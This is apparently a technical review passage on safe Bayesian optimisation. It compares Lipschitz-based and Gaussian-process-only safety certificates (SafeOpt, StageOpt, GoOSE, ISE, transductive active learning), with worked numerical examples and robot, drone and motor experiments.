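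More accurate measurements make the search less safe in this example. If the lower bound at the seed were only 0.8, the search with L = 0.8 would stop at 1.0, well inside the safe region. Further readings at the seed raise the lower bound to 1.0, and the search then adds the three unsafe settings. The confidence intervals hold throughout, so reducing δ can help only by accident, because it widens them.

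Measurements can sometimes show that L is too small. For example, accurate measurements of 1.1 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 0.5 prove that the slope reaches at least 1. But the search may test an unsafe setting before it takes the second measurement, as it can in the example with L = 0.5. Measurements can never prove that L is large enough, because g might drop sharply between two tested points. Methods that estimate L from data need a further assumption to rule this out.

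Tokmak and colleagues show both errors in an experiment with one parameter, where the true function had norm 5. SafeOpt did not find the best setting within the available tests when given a norm bound of 25, and it tested unsafe points when given a bound of 1. In simulated robot experiments, a low bound likewise led to frequent violations, such as crashes of a lunar lander, while a high bound mostly led to overly cautious exploration or an early stop. The norm bound set both the width of the confidence intervals and the assumed steepness in these runs, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from each.

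An underestimate is more serious than an overestimate because it can damage the machine or hurt the patient, whereas an overestimate slows the search and may keep it from finding a better setting. That is a reason to err on the high side, but only within limits. In the straight-line example, a constant ten times too large raises the number of steps from one to 22, and on a grid it may prevent the first step.

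### One constant for places and directions that differ

L must be at least as large as the function's steepest slope, and the search uses that same value everywhere. Hübotter and colleagues point out that a constraint may be flat in one direction, where expansion could be quick, and steep in another, where it has to be slow.

Suppose g falls by 10 per unit of a parameter p and by 1 per unit of a parameter q. With Euclidean distance, the smallest valid constant is √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05. A lower bound 0.5 above the threshold therefore certifies points up to about 0.05 away in every direction, although the search could safely have gone 0.5 along q, about ten times as far.

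A different measure of distance solves this particular problem. Sui and colleagues allow any metric d, so the user can set

d = 10·|p − p′| + |q − q′|, with L = 1.

The same lower bound now certifies points up to 0.05 away along p and 0.5 away along q. Some such scaling is necessary anyway when parameters have different units, like the drone's time constant in seconds and its unitless damping ratio. But the user must now know a steepness bound for each parameter instead of one overall, and underestimating any of them can lead to unsafe points being certified.

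Rescaling the parameters does not help when the same parameter has a gentle effect in one place and a sharp effect in another. For example, g might start at 1 and fall with slope 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 1, then fall with slope 10 and reach the threshold of zero at x = 1.05. A single constant for the whole range has to be 10. With ε = 0.05, the search then needs 15 steps to cross the gentle part, compared with one step if it could use a constant of 0.5 there.

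We should expect steep drops of this kind in machines, and Tokmak and colleagues argue that they occur mainly in unsafe regions. They describe a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a number a at every time step, so the distance shrinks towards zero if a is below 1 and grows without limit if a is above 1. Suppose the system starts at distance 1, and the safety function is 1 minus the distance after 100,000 steps, with a threshold of zero. Settings up to a = 1 are then safe. The safety function's slope has a magnitude of 4.5 at a = 0.9999, 100,000 at a = 1 and about 2.2 billion at a = 1.0001. A Lipschitz constant that covers all three points is 22,000 times larger than one that covers only the safe settings.

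The safety guarantee does not need the larger figure, provided that g is continuous and the possible settings form a range without gaps. On a straight line from a safe point x to a point inside its ball, g would have to reach the threshold h before becoming unsafe, and the line would stay in the safe region until then. If L bounds the slope in that region, g cannot reach h within a distance of (g(x) − h)/L, which is at least the radius of the ball. The slope outside the safe region makes no difference, so the user could choose L for the safe region alone. However, the exact extent of that region is unknown, and the slope may already be high just inside the boundary, as it is at a = 1.

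In a related approach, Tokmak and colleagues place several cubes of increasing size around each tested setting and give each cube its own norm bound, which can be smaller than the bound for the whole domain. Each cube also has its own grid, so neighbouring settings are closer together and LΔ, or its equivalent in terms of d_k, is smaller. However, their method estimates each cube's norm bound from the data.

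Hübotter and colleagues also object that L stays fixed for the whole run. After fifty tests, the GP may show that g is almost flat across a large area, but the growth rule still assumes that g could fall at the maximum rate immediately beyond any certified point. On two artificial problems and a simulated drone, they compared SafeOpt, using either true or estimated Lipschitz constants, with two methods that certify points using only the GP. The GP-only methods matched or beat the best of the others on all three problems. They attribute this partly to less conservative expansion, but their methods also chose test points by a different rule, so the comparison does not isolate how much using L hurts performance.

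## Expanding with the Gaussian process alone

The usual way to avoid choosing a Lipschitz constant is to leave it out. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, made this change when they ran SafeOpt on a real robot for the first time, because they saw L as one more number to tune. Their rule uses only the candidate's own GP interval:

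x enters S_t if l_t^i(x) ≥ h_i for every i from 1 to n.

In their longer 2016 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues add that the kernel already contains an assumption about smoothness, and that people find a kernel easier to specify than a Lipschitz constant on its own. This version also keeps the seed S_0 in the safe set permanently, so at least one point is always available to test.

Sui and colleagues offer the same rule for StageOpt, for cases where L is hard to estimate well. They describe it at the start of their experiments but do not say which experiments used it. If the tests on random functions used it, that would explain how the safe sets in those tests could grow.

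### Why the rule is safe

Suppose that the confidence intervals hold, as they do with probability at least 1 − δ. Any point x that the search tests either belongs to the seed, and is safe by assumption, or satisfies

g_i(x) ≥ l_t^i(x) ≥ h_i for every i.

The GP-only rule is safe under weaker assumptions than the Lipschitz rule, which requires a valid L in addition to the same intervals. Its proof also needs no induction, because the certificate for x does not depend on any earlier safe set.

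The argument works for any valid lower bound. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) takes its bounds from "uncertainty tubes" and certifies points by the same condition. Its safety theorem, which applies to each iteration, also follows from testing only inside the safe set.

### Where the expansion proof breaks

The convergence proof for the Lipschitz rule uses a narrow confidence interval at an expander x to certify that a neighbour x′ is safe. Without the Lipschitz constant L, this step can fail no matter how many times the search measures x.

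Suppose the kernel is squared exponential with amplitude κ = 1, the threshold is 0 and β = 2. Let x and x′ be neighbours on a grid, half a length scale apart, with g(x) = 1, and suppose that g changes by at most 1.5 per length scale. The Lipschitz rule certifies x′ once the lower bound at x reaches 0.75. Under the GP-only rule, even if g(x) is known exactly, x′ has a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so its lower bound is −0.06. Further readings at x therefore cannot certify x′. If the search has no other point to test, it stops with x′ uncertified, although x′ belongs to the reachable safe set.

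Berkenkamp and colleagues write that full exploration of that set is "difficult to prove" for their version. Tokmak and colleagues give the loss of exploration guarantees as a reason to keep some explicit limit on how fast g can change.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) instead changes the target by defining a reachable safe set through the GP itself. This set contains the points that every well-behaved GP would eventually classify as safe if the search kept reducing the uncertainty over the current safe set to at most ε. The missing step then holds by definition. But this target depends on the kernel and on β as well as on g, so a poor choice of kernel can shrink both the target and the region the search explores.

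### How far one reading reaches

The size of a GP-only step is easy to calculate for a single noise-free reading. Suppose the reading at x is y, which is above a threshold of 0. At a distance d from x, the squared exponential kernel gives a correlation of ρ = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)). The mean there is ρy and the standard deviation is κ√(1 − ρ²), so the rule certifies the point when

ρy ≥ βκ√(1 − ρ²).

Squaring both sides and solving for d gives

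d ≤ ℓ √ln(1 + (y/(βκ))²).

For y = κ = 1, the certified radius is 0.47 length scales at β = 2, 0.25 at β = 4 and 0.10 at β = 10.

When y is small compared with βκ, the radius is close to y divided by βκ/ℓ, which is the step a Lipschitz rule with L = βκ/ℓ would take. The kernel and β together therefore imply a steepness bound, although the user never enters one. Because ln(1 + u) is never more than u, the GP-only radius after one reading never exceeds the radius from that Lipschitz rule. For the Matérn kernel used on the drone, the implied steepness is about √3βκ/ℓ, and the radius at β = 2 is 0.32 length scales.

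The norm bound gave L = Bκ/ℓ for the squared exponential kernel. The theoretical β is always at least B, so after one reading the GP-only rule certifies no larger a radius than the Lipschitz rule with this worst-case constant. With B = β = 10, the GP-only radius is 0.0998 length scales and the Lipschitz radius is 0.1000. Dropping L therefore gains nothing on the first step if the user keeps a theoretically valid β. The much longer steps at β = 2 come from assuming that the function stays within two standard deviations of the GP mean, which the norm bound may not support.

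### What several readings add

Because the GP combines readings, its steps lengthen as data accumulate. Suppose the search has taken noise-free readings of 1 at settings half a length scale apart. With β = 2 and κ = 1, the certified distance beyond the last reading is 0.47 length scales after one reading, 0.60 after two and 0.79 after three. Three equal values in a row make a sudden drop less likely under the model. If the three readings instead fall from 1.4 to 1.2 to 1.0 towards the edge, the distance is 0.73, because the model predicts a further decline.

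The effect is larger between readings. Two readings of 1 can certify the point halfway between them even when each is 0.94 length scales from it, twice the distance at which a single reading can certify a point.

These figures are for exact measurements and a very smooth kernel. Noisy readings constrain the function less, and a Matérn kernel with the same length scale allows the function to change direction more abruptly. The certificates also depend on the kernel being right over the whole distance they cover. Under a squared exponential kernel, it is unusual for a function to stay flat for two length scales and then drop sharply, but a machine near its stability limit could plausibly behave this way.

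### A convergence proof without L

The counterexample above used a coarse grid. For settings that form a continuous range, Prajapat and colleagues proved that the GP-only rule converges, in their work on exploring robots. In the simpler case where the experimenter can choose settings freely, the proof runs as follows.

Suppose the search tests any certified point whose interval is at least ε wide, and stops when no such point remains. By the information argument described earlier, it stops after at most about C₁β²γ/ε² tests. Take a continuous path that starts at a seed point with a lower bound at or above the threshold 0, and suppose that g is at least ε all along it. If some point on the path were still uncertified when the search stops, its lower bound would be below 0. Because the lower bound is continuous, it would then equal 0 at some point z on the path. That point would be certified,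 so its interval would be narrower than ε and its upper bound would be below ε, which contradicts the assumption that g(z) is at least ε. The search has therefore certified the whole path.

The continuity of the lower bound plays the role that L plays in the original proof. Prajapat and colleagues need further assumptions because a robot must travel to each measurement location and return. These assumptions exclude, for example, a pendulum that can turn in only one direction, since it could not back away after detecting an obstacle.

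On a grid, the lower bound can jump from above the threshold to below it without equalling it. The proof still holds if the jumps are small. Let η be the largest change in the lower bound between neighbouring settings. When every interval in the safe set is narrower than ε, a certified point x with g(x) ≥ ε + η has a lower bound above η, so its neighbours have lower bounds above 0. The search then certifies every setting it can reach through a chain of neighbours that each have g ≥ ε + η.

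For the squared exponential kernel and a grid spacing of Δ,

η ≤ (‖μ_t‖ + β_t) κΔ/ℓ,

where ‖μ_t‖ is the norm of the GP mean, which the user can calculate from the data. (If the search intersects its intervals over time, the largest value so far applies.) With ‖μ_t‖ = β_t = 2, κ = 1 and 20 settings per length scale, η is at most 0.2. This has the same form as the margin ε + LΔ that the Lipschitz rule needs on a grid, with (‖μ_t‖ + β_t)κ/ℓ in place of L. The GP-only rule can thus have an exploration guarantee on a fine grid, but for a different target from the original one, and only if the search narrows every interval in the safe set. Measuring only selected expanders may not be enough.

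### Using the GP and a Lipschitz constant together

An engineer who does know a valid L can add it to the GP-only rule. Prajapat and colleagues certify a point x if

l_t(z) − L · d(x, z) ≥ h for at least one point z anywhere in the domain.

Choosing z = x in the combined rule gives the GP-only rule, so adding L never removes a point from the certified set. If L is valid and the intervals hold, every added point is safe, by the same three inequalities that prove the original rule safe. The combined rule also certifies every point that the original does, because the original restricts z to the previous safe set.

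The next table compares the three rules for the readings of 1 described above, with β = 2 and κ = 1. It gives the distance in length scales certified beyond the last reading, after one update from a safe set containing only the tested settings. The table uses two Lipschitz constants, a fairly tight one of 1.5 per length scale and a loose one of 10.

| Readings | GP only | Lipschitz, L = 1.5 | Both, L = 1.5 | Lipschitz, L = 10 | Both, L = 10 |
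|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

With the tight constant, the Lipschitz rule allows a longer step than the GP after one or two readings, but a shorter one after three. The combined rule reaches furthest because it uses the GP's lower bound at an untested point about half a length scale out, then adds a Lipschitz step from there. The loose constant adds nothing to the combined rule and severely limits the Lipschitz rule.

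On a continuous range, the original rule can match the GP-only rule if the algorithm applies it repeatedly between tests. With L = 10, it would approach 0.79 in steps of at most 0.10. On a grid with settings 0.15 length scales apart, it could not expand the safe region at all, because the first step needs a lower bound of 1.5. The GP-only rule would certify five new settings after three readings.

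After one reading, GP-only expansion therefore outperforms the Lipschitz rule whenever the Lipschitz constant L is much larger than βκ/ℓ. Each useful reading lowers the value of L above which this holds.

Fiedler and colleagues argue that an algorithm should use a known Lipschitz bound because it is extra knowledge. The combined rule supports this when the bound is known. But if L is a guess and is too small, the combined rule can certify unsafe points that the GP alone would have excluded, so an engineer who trusts the kernel but not L is safer with the GP-only rule.

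Prajapat and colleagues also prove full exploration for the combined rule, with the same limit on the number of tests. With L, the search only needs to measure points that the Lipschitz extension has certified but whose own GP lower bound is at or below the threshold, so it can ignore the interior of the safe set. The theorem does not guarantee a larger explored region or fewer tests in the worst case than the version without L, so any saving has to be shown experimentally.

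They tested this with a simulated wheeled robot in ten random environments, with four runs in each. The version with L used the true Lipschitz constant, and all versions used intervals of about 1.7 standard deviations on each side. Every version explored the whole reachable region without entering an unsafe area, and the version with L finished sooner. It had both a larger certified set and a smaller set of points to measure, and the comparison does not show how much each advantage contributed. Using the true constant is also the best case for the version with L, and few engineers would know that constant.

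### Finding expanders without L

The original test for an expander takes the upper bound u_t(x) and subtracts L times the distance from x to a point outside the safe set. To avoid using L, Berkenkamp and colleagues instead add an artificial, noise-free measurement of u_t(x) at x, recalculate the GP, and count the points outside the safe set whose lower bounds now reach the threshold. If there is at least one, x is an expander.

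The calculation has a simple form when β stays fixed. Let ρ be the correlation between the values at x and x′ given the data so far. After the hypothetical reading, the lower bound at x′ becomes

μ(x′) + βσ(x′) · (ρ − √(1 − ρ²)).

The new lower bound equals the old lower bound if ρ = 0 and the old upper bound if ρ = 1. Suppose μ(x′) = 0.1, σ(x′) = 0.5, β = 2 and the threshold is 0. A correlation of 0.8 gives a new lower bound of 0.3, so x is an expander. A correlation of 0.6 gives −0.1, so evaluating x cannot certify x′ as safe.

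This test can miss points that two measurements would certify together. Suppose x′ lies between two safe but untested settings, each 0.9 length scales away under a squared exponential kernel with κ = 1. With β = 2, an optimistic reading of 2 at either setting alone gives x′ a lower bound of −0.16, while the same reading at both would give 1.21. If x′ is the only uncertified point nearby, neither setting counts as an expander, and StageOpt's expansion stage would stop without measuring them.

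Expanding with the GP alone also takes more computation than using a Lipschitz expander. A direct implementation recalculates the GP's matrix inverse for every safe point. The formula above avoids this, but the algorithm still has to check pairs of points before each test. With 2,000 safe settings and 8,000 uncertified ones, there are 16 million pairs.

SafeOpt only needs the candidate with the widest interval, and Berkenkamp and colleagues use this to reduce the computation. Their program first finds the widest interval among the possible maximisers. It then checks only safe points with wider intervals, starting with the widest, and stops at the first expander. In the later drone experiments, all the computation took well under a second per test on an ordinary laptop. The same ordering would suit StageOpt's expansion stage, but that stage has no maximisers to shorten the list. Once the safe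 set is complete, the program would have to check every safe point to confirm that no expanders remain.

### Testing only the boundary

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) remove the hypothetical measurements in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeCtrlBO, has the same two stages as StageOpt. During expansion, it tests the most uncertain of the safe boundary points, where the lower bound of at least one constraint equals its threshold.

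They justify this with a theorem that uncertainty increases along a straight line from an outlying tested point to the nearby boundary, so the most uncertain point in that outer region lies on the boundary. The proof assumes noise-free readings and tested points clustered around the seed, and it relies on a claim about distances that is not true in general. For example, suppose the line runs from a tested point at (0, 0) to a boundary point at (1, 0), and another tested point lies at (0.45, 0.9). The line initially gets closer to that other point, where the GP has more information. The theorem therefore describes early expansion reasonably well but is less reliable once tests have spread across the domain.

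Prajapat and colleagues provide better support for the idea. Their proof needs narrow intervals only at the boundary of the certified set, so testing boundary points is enough for full exploration on a continuous range. On a grid, hardly any setting has a lower bound exactly equal to the threshold, so a program has to accept points whose lower bound is close to it.

Wang and colleagues also prove that their expansion stage ends with a complete safe region after finitely many tests. However, they define the complete region as the algorithm's safe set once its boundary intervals are narrow enough. The theorem therefore gives a stopping time but doesn't measure how much of the true safe region the search has found.

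Each method tuned six controller gains for an electric motor in five runs of 100 tests. SafeCtrlBO used an additive kernel, which builds a model of many parameters from one-dimensional kernels and is slow to compute. Replacing the usual expanders with boundary points cut the computing time per test from about 48 seconds to 28. This saving is useful but modest, since tuning tests of this kind can take several minutes each. SafeCtrlBO also found the best controller, though this may be because it used a different kernel.

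The safety results show how much a GP-only certificate depends on its model. In simulations, SafeCtrlBO and the versions of SafeOpt and StageOpt designed for many parameters violated no constraints. On the motor, SafeCtrlBO and SafeOpt each had 39 violations in 500 tests, and StageOpt had 61. Wang and colleagues say that most of SafeCtrlBO's violations involved a minimum level of performance, a few involved the final motor speed, and the limit that protected the hardware was never violated. They treat the violated limits as soft, and suggest that a more cautious kernel would have reduced the violations but required more tests.

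### The quadrotor tests

The first hardware test of the GP-only rule, in 2015, tuned a simpler drone controller than the one described at the start. This controller had two gains, one for position error and one for velocity. Berkenkamp and colleagues allowed values from −0.6 to 0.1 for each, on a grid of 10,000 combinations, and deliberately included positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. The search started at (−0.4, −0.4), a stable but poor controller, and used the Matérn kernel with a length scale of 0.05 for both gains and β = 2.

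Utility and safety were the same function, a score based on tracking error and control effort during a one-metre move. The safety threshold was slightly below the initial controller's score, to give that controller some margin. In 30 tests, the search found a much faster and smoother controller, and no controller it tried scored below the threshold. Ordinary GP-UCB would have started with gains of (0.1, 0.1), where uncertainty was greatest, and made the drone unstable.

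Thirty safe tests are compatible with a risk of up to about 9.5% per test, by the calculation used for the stimulation trials. The researchers also did not run the Lipschitz version for comparison, so the experiment shows that GP-only expansion can work on a real machine, but not that it works better than the Lipschitz version.

The model settings raise a further doubt. The 2015 paper sets the amplitude and noise to 5% and 10% of the initial controller's cost, while the 2016 paper uses the same percentages of the controller's score, which measures only the margin above the threshold. The formula for the score suggests a margin of 5% of the cost. With the 2015 settings, the margin would equal the amplitude and the noise would be twice as large, so the GP would need about 20 readings of the initial controller to certify it, which is inconsistent with a search that covered the safe region in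 30 tests. With the 2016 settings, one reading is enough, but the margin is 20 times the amplitude. A function that large has a norm of at least 20, so the theoretical β would be at least 20 instead of 2.

For the later controller with a time constant and a damping ratio, Berkenkamp and colleagues chose more cautious Gaussian process settings for tracking performance, with an amplitude of 20% of the initial cost, noise of 5% and a length scale of 0.05. These proved conservative on the real drone. The angular velocity limit of 0.5 radians per second left little room for expansion, because the drone could hardly make the move below 0.4 and the margin was usually less than 0.1. With the kernel they used for this constraint, a noise-free margin reading of 0.1 certifies only controller settings within 0.024. The assumed noise was also 0.1, so the search would need about five readings averaging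 0.1 at one controller setting just to bring the lower bound there above zero.

In the circular flights, the researchers kept the limit on angular velocity and also required an average tracking error of at most 0.2 metres. They again recorded no violations. They then used the GP to apply what they had learned at 1 metre per second to higher speeds, adding speed as an input to the kernel with a length scale of 0.25. At each step they chose the highest speed for which the GP certified at least one controller as safe. The drone safely reached 1.8 metres per second, where the best controller only just met the tracking limit. The kernel took the place of a Lipschitz constant for speed, and the first test at each new speed relied on that kernel being right.

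## Choosing measurements by goal or by information gained

The GP-only rule changes which points a search may test, but the search can still waste tests by choosing badly among them. StageOpt measures the expander with the widest interval, even if no setting beyond it could be the best or the result would reveal little about those settings. Later methods keep the safety certificates but choose measurements differently.

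### Expanding only towards suggested points

Goal-oriented safe exploration (GoOSE), which Turchetta and colleagues compared with StageOpt, is an add-on for an ordinary optimiser that does not account for safety, such as GP-UCB. The optimiser suggests points, and GoOSE learns only enough about the safety function to accept or reject each suggestion.

GoOSE keeps two sets. The pessimistic set contains the points that the Lipschitz rule certifies as safe. The optimistic set contains the points that the search might still certify later. A point x′ belongs to it if some z in the safe set satisfies

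u_t(z) − L · d(z, x′) − ε ≥ h,

or if x′ can be reached by repeating this step. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. The optimiser suggests a point x* from the optimistic set.
2. If x* is in the pessimistic set, GoOSE measures the utility there.
3. If not, GoOSE measures the safety function at safe points until x* either enters the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic one.
4. The optimiser then makes its next suggestion.

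In the third step, GoOSE ranks the uncertified points by how useful they are for reaching x*, for example by their path length to it. It takes the highest-ranked point that at least one expander could certify, and tests whichever of those expanders has the widest interval. It ignores safe points whose intervals are already narrower than ε.

In the earlier example, L = 2, the safe set runs from 0 to 0.50, and the upper bounds on g are 1.12 at 0, 1.05 at 0.25 and 1.10 at 0.50. If the optimiser suggests 0.30, GoOSE measures the utility there immediately, while StageOpt would test 0.50 to expand the safe set. If the optimiser suggests 0.70, only 0.25 and 0.50 could certify it, and GoOSE tests 0.50 because the interval there is wider. If the optimiser suggests 1.20, which is too far for any of the three points to certify, GoOSE works towards 1.05, the farthest setting that one of them could certify.

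GoOSE's guarantee requires a Lipschitz constant. Turchetta and colleagues use the kernel distance d_k, for which the norm bound B is a valid constant, so the theory needs no separate guess. With probability at least 1 − δ, every test is safe, and GoOSE needs at most t* safety measurements to settle both sets, which then contain all of R̄_ε(S_0) and nothing outside R̄_0(S_0). The formula for t* is almost the same as StageOpt's, so GoOSE needs about as many measurements in the worst case, but it reaches that case only if the optimiser keeps suggesting points that require full expansion.

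A corollary on utility states that, apart from the safety measurements, the optimiser ends up testing the same points as if it had started with the final safe set. Any guarantee it has for a fixed set, such as GP-UCB's limit on the average shortfall, therefore carries over. The corollary assumes only that the optimiser is deterministic, which is not quite enough. The result holds for GP-UCB because removing lower-scoring points never changes which point scores highest, but a deterministic rule that picked the point with the median score could choose differently once the set shrank.

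In the experiments on random functions, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 3 and replaced the Lipschitz constant with GP intervals because the constant is hard to estimate. The theorem therefore does not cover the version of GoOSE that outperformed StageOpt and SafeOpt.

Their largest test simulated a Mars rover that had to find a safe path to a given destination. They used terrain maps from 16 sites, divided into 10-metre squares, with four pairs of start and destination on each map. The rover could climb slopes of 30 degrees, and they set the safety limit at 25. The table shows the results for GoOSE and an earlier planning method, SEO, as percentages of the results for a method that expands the safe set without regard to the destination.

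| Method | Measurements before the first path | Travel cost of exploration | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest measurements. SEO had a much lower travel cost because it plans to minimise it, but it is not guaranteed to find a path when one exists. On 800 artificial maps, the method without a destination needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE.

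Unlike the rover's destination, an optimiser's suggestions may change and may not be worth reaching. With β = 3 and κ = 1, GP-UCB gives every unexplored setting an upper bound of 3, so it ranks a distant unknown setting above a safe one with a known utility of 2. GoOSE then has to expand towards the distant setting until it can certify that setting as safe or rule it out. Hübotter and colleagues point out that this can take until every safe point's interval is narrower than ε. In their tests, GoOSE's expansion strategy failed on a one-parameter problem and on the tuning of a simulated drone.

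### Measuring what reveals most about safety

The width of an interval is an indirect measure of how useful a test would be. A wide interval at x means that g(x) is uncertain, but expanding the safe region requires learning whether other points are safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) introduces ISE, a method that measures usefulness directly and chooses tests by the information they are likely to give about safety. ISE certifies points by the GP-only rule and needs no Lipschitz constant.

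For any point z, let Ψ(z) be 1 if z is safe and 0 if it is not. The GP gives a probability for each, and the entropy of Ψ(z) measures how uncertain the classification is. If the GP mean is exactly at the threshold, the two outcomes are equally likely and the entropy is one bit, the same as for a fair coin. If the mean is two standard deviations from the threshold, the entropy is only 0.16 bits. ISE calculates how much a measurement at x would reduce this entropy on average, and chooses

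x_t = the x in the safe set with the largest expected reduction in the entropy of Ψ(z) for any point z.

The exact average has no simple formula, so Bottero and colleagues approximate the entropy by a bell-shaped curve that matches it closely. When the mean at z is at the threshold, the expected reduction in bits becomes

1 − √((1 − ρ²r) / (1 − 0.08ρ²r)), where r = σ_t(x)² / (σ_t(x)² + σ²).

Here ρ is the correlation between g(x) and g(z), and r is the share of the measurement's variance that comes from uncertainty about g(x) rather than from noise. The table applies the formula to three safe settings.

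| Setting | Standard deviation of g(x) | Correlation with g(z) | Noise level | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.12 bits |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.52 bits |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.22 bits |

If all three are expanders, StageOpt tests A because its interval is the widest. ISE tests B, which is more closely related to z. StageOpt ranks B and C equally because their intervals are equally wide, although noise makes a reading at C much less useful.

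ISE also needs no grid, because it can search for the best x and z over a continuous range. But this search has twice as many variables as there are parameters, and it can have several local optima. For problems with many parameters, Bottero and colleagues restrict each round to a random line through the space.

Every certified point is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, by the same argument as for the GP-only rule. The 2022 paper proves less about expansion, showing only that if the safe set stops growing, the GP's variance eventually falls below any chosen level ε at every safe point. The search therefore cannot leave part of the safe set unexplored forever, but the result does not show that the safe set is complete when it stops growing.

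The theorem's bound on the number of tests contains the factor exp(0.46M²/ε), where M bounds the size of the GP mean in the safe set. With M = 1, σ = 0.05 and a target variance of 0.0025, the bound exceeds 10⁸⁰ tests. It is this large because ISE gains almost nothing by measuring a point that is clearly safe. If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the point is already ten standard deviations above the threshold, so ISE measures elsewhere. The bound still includes the tests needed to reduce the variance at this point further.

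Bottero and colleagues drew 100 functions of two parameters from a GP and ran 100 tests on each, with β = 2. They compared ISE with StageOpt's expansion stage for several values of L. Every method certified points by the GP-only rule, so L only determined which points counted as expanders. ISE certified at least as large a share of the domain as StageOpt did with the best of these values. ISE also did about as well as the hypothetical-measurement test of Berkenkamp and colleagues, which avoids L too. In this experiment, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding L rather than from measuring information.

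The one-parameter function g(x) = e⁻ˣ + 0.05 shows how L affects the choice of tests even when it isn't used to decide which settings are safe. The function is far above the threshold when x is negative and very close to it when x is large. If L is too small, nearly every safe setting counts as an expander, and StageOpt wastes tests on negative x. If L is too large, no expanders remain once the mean gets close to the threshold.

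Choosing measurements by information gained had a clearer advantage when the noise varied across the domain. In problems with nine and ten parameters, Bottero and colleagues made one half of the domain noisier than the other and placed an equally good optimum in each half. Over 70 runs, ISE came closer to the optimum than both alternatives. Methods that consider only interval widths also kept testing the noisy half.

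### Adding a search for the optimum

ISE ignores utility, so it would explore a poor region as readily as a good one. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* adds a second quantity, the information that a test would give about the highest utility in the safe set. The combined method, ISE-BO, tests the safe point where the larger of the two quantities is highest. Both are amounts of information, so ISE-BO does not have to compare different units, such as newtons and degrees, as SafeOpt does. The paper still advises putting utility and safety on the same scale.

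For a finite set of settings, the paper uses the GP to define a reachable safe set and proves that ISE eventually certifies all of it. A second theorem, for a simplified form of the utility term, shows that ISE-BO certifies the best setting in that set and reduces the uncertainty about its value to any chosen level. In both theorems, the number of tests is the number of truly safe settings multiplied by a term that contains the same exponential factor as the 2022 theorem.

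ISE-BO did about as well as SafeOpt on 50 functions of two parameters, with 100 tests each, and on a simulated Furuta pendulum. On the 50 functions, both had the same average rate of safety violations. ISE-BO did better on a one-parameter function designed to be difficult, in which the best setting lay beyond a long stretch where g was only just above the threshold. To cross that stretch, a search has to measure g there very accurately. ISE-BO did so once it had learned the value of a nearer, lower peak, while SafeOpt took longer when its Lipschitz constant was too high or too low.

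### Learning about chosen targets

Transductive active learning, the framework of Hübotter and colleagues, separates two sets that earlier methods had linked. The sample set contains the points that the search may measure, and the target set contains the points that the measurements should give information about. In safe Bayesian optimisation, the sample set is the safe set. The targets are all the points, inside or outside the safe set, that could still be the best safe point. A target's upper bound on safety must be at or above the threshold, and its upper bound on utility must be at least as high as the highest lower bound on utility in the safe set.

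The framework has two main rules. ITL measures the safe point that gives the most information about all the targets together. VTL measures the safe point that most reduces the sum of the variances at the targets. The second rule is equivalent to choosing

x_t = the x in the safe set with the largest sum, over targets x′, of σ_t(x′)² · ρ(x, x′)²,

where ρ(x, x′) is the correlation between a measurement at x and the function's value at x′. Suppose there are two targets, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2. A safe point with correlations of 0.6 and 0.1 scores 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.090. Another with correlations of 0.2 and 0.9 scores 0.042, so VTL measures the first. Once no point in some direction could be the best, there are no targets there, and the search has no reason to expand that way. This is the same aim as GoOSE's, but without a separate optimiser to suggest distant points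 one at a time.

These rules can also choose a measurement that helps to certify a setting but is not enough by itself. In the earlier example, an uncertified setting x′ lay between two untested safe settings, and neither safe setting counted as an expander because neither could certify x′ alone. With κ = 1, an exact reading at one of them, 0.9 length scales from x′, reduces the variance at x′ from 1 to 0.56, and readings at both reduce it to 0.26. If x′ is a target, VTL therefore measures both, and the second reading may certify it. ISE can make progress here in the same way.

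### The transductive convergence theorem

Measurements inside the safe set S can reduce uncertainty at a point outside it only so far. Hübotter and colleagues call what remains the irreducible uncertainty, written η_S(x′). It is the standard deviation that the GP would still have at x′ if the search knew g exactly at every point in S. After n measurements, the theorem gives

σ_n(x′)² ≤ η_S(x′)² + C · γ/√n,

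where γ is the most information about the targets that n measurements in S can provide. The second term vanishes as n grows, provided that γ grows more slowly than √n. The constant C can be very large, because the proof makes it grow with the number of safe settings divided by the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. For the squared exponential kernel, that ratio is 17 for two settings half a length scale apart and 159 for three in a row.

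The result also assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a measurement is never more useful after other measurements than before them. This assumption can fail, for example when one reading equals the target's value plus an unknown offset and a second reading gives only the offset. The second reading alone gives no information about the target, but the two together give its exact value. A rule that considers only the next measurement may therefore undervalue the second reading. The assumption always holds for ITL when every safe point is also a target, but in safe optimisation many safe points are not targets because they are clearly not the best. Hübotter and colleagues extend the analysis to cases where the assumption holds only approximately, though with a larger constant.

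The guarantee for safe optimisation combines this theorem with the confidence intervals. It assumes that the unknown functions have a bounded norm, which enters β, and that the reducible part of the uncertainty converges to zero. It does not require a Lipschitz constant. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test is safe, and after finitely many tests ITL recommends a setting whose utility is within ε of the best in its reachable safe set. The bound on the number of tests has the same form as StageOpt's, with one full period of learning for each safe setting that might join the set. The proof for changing safe sets covers ITL but not VTL, although VTL did slightly better in the experiments.

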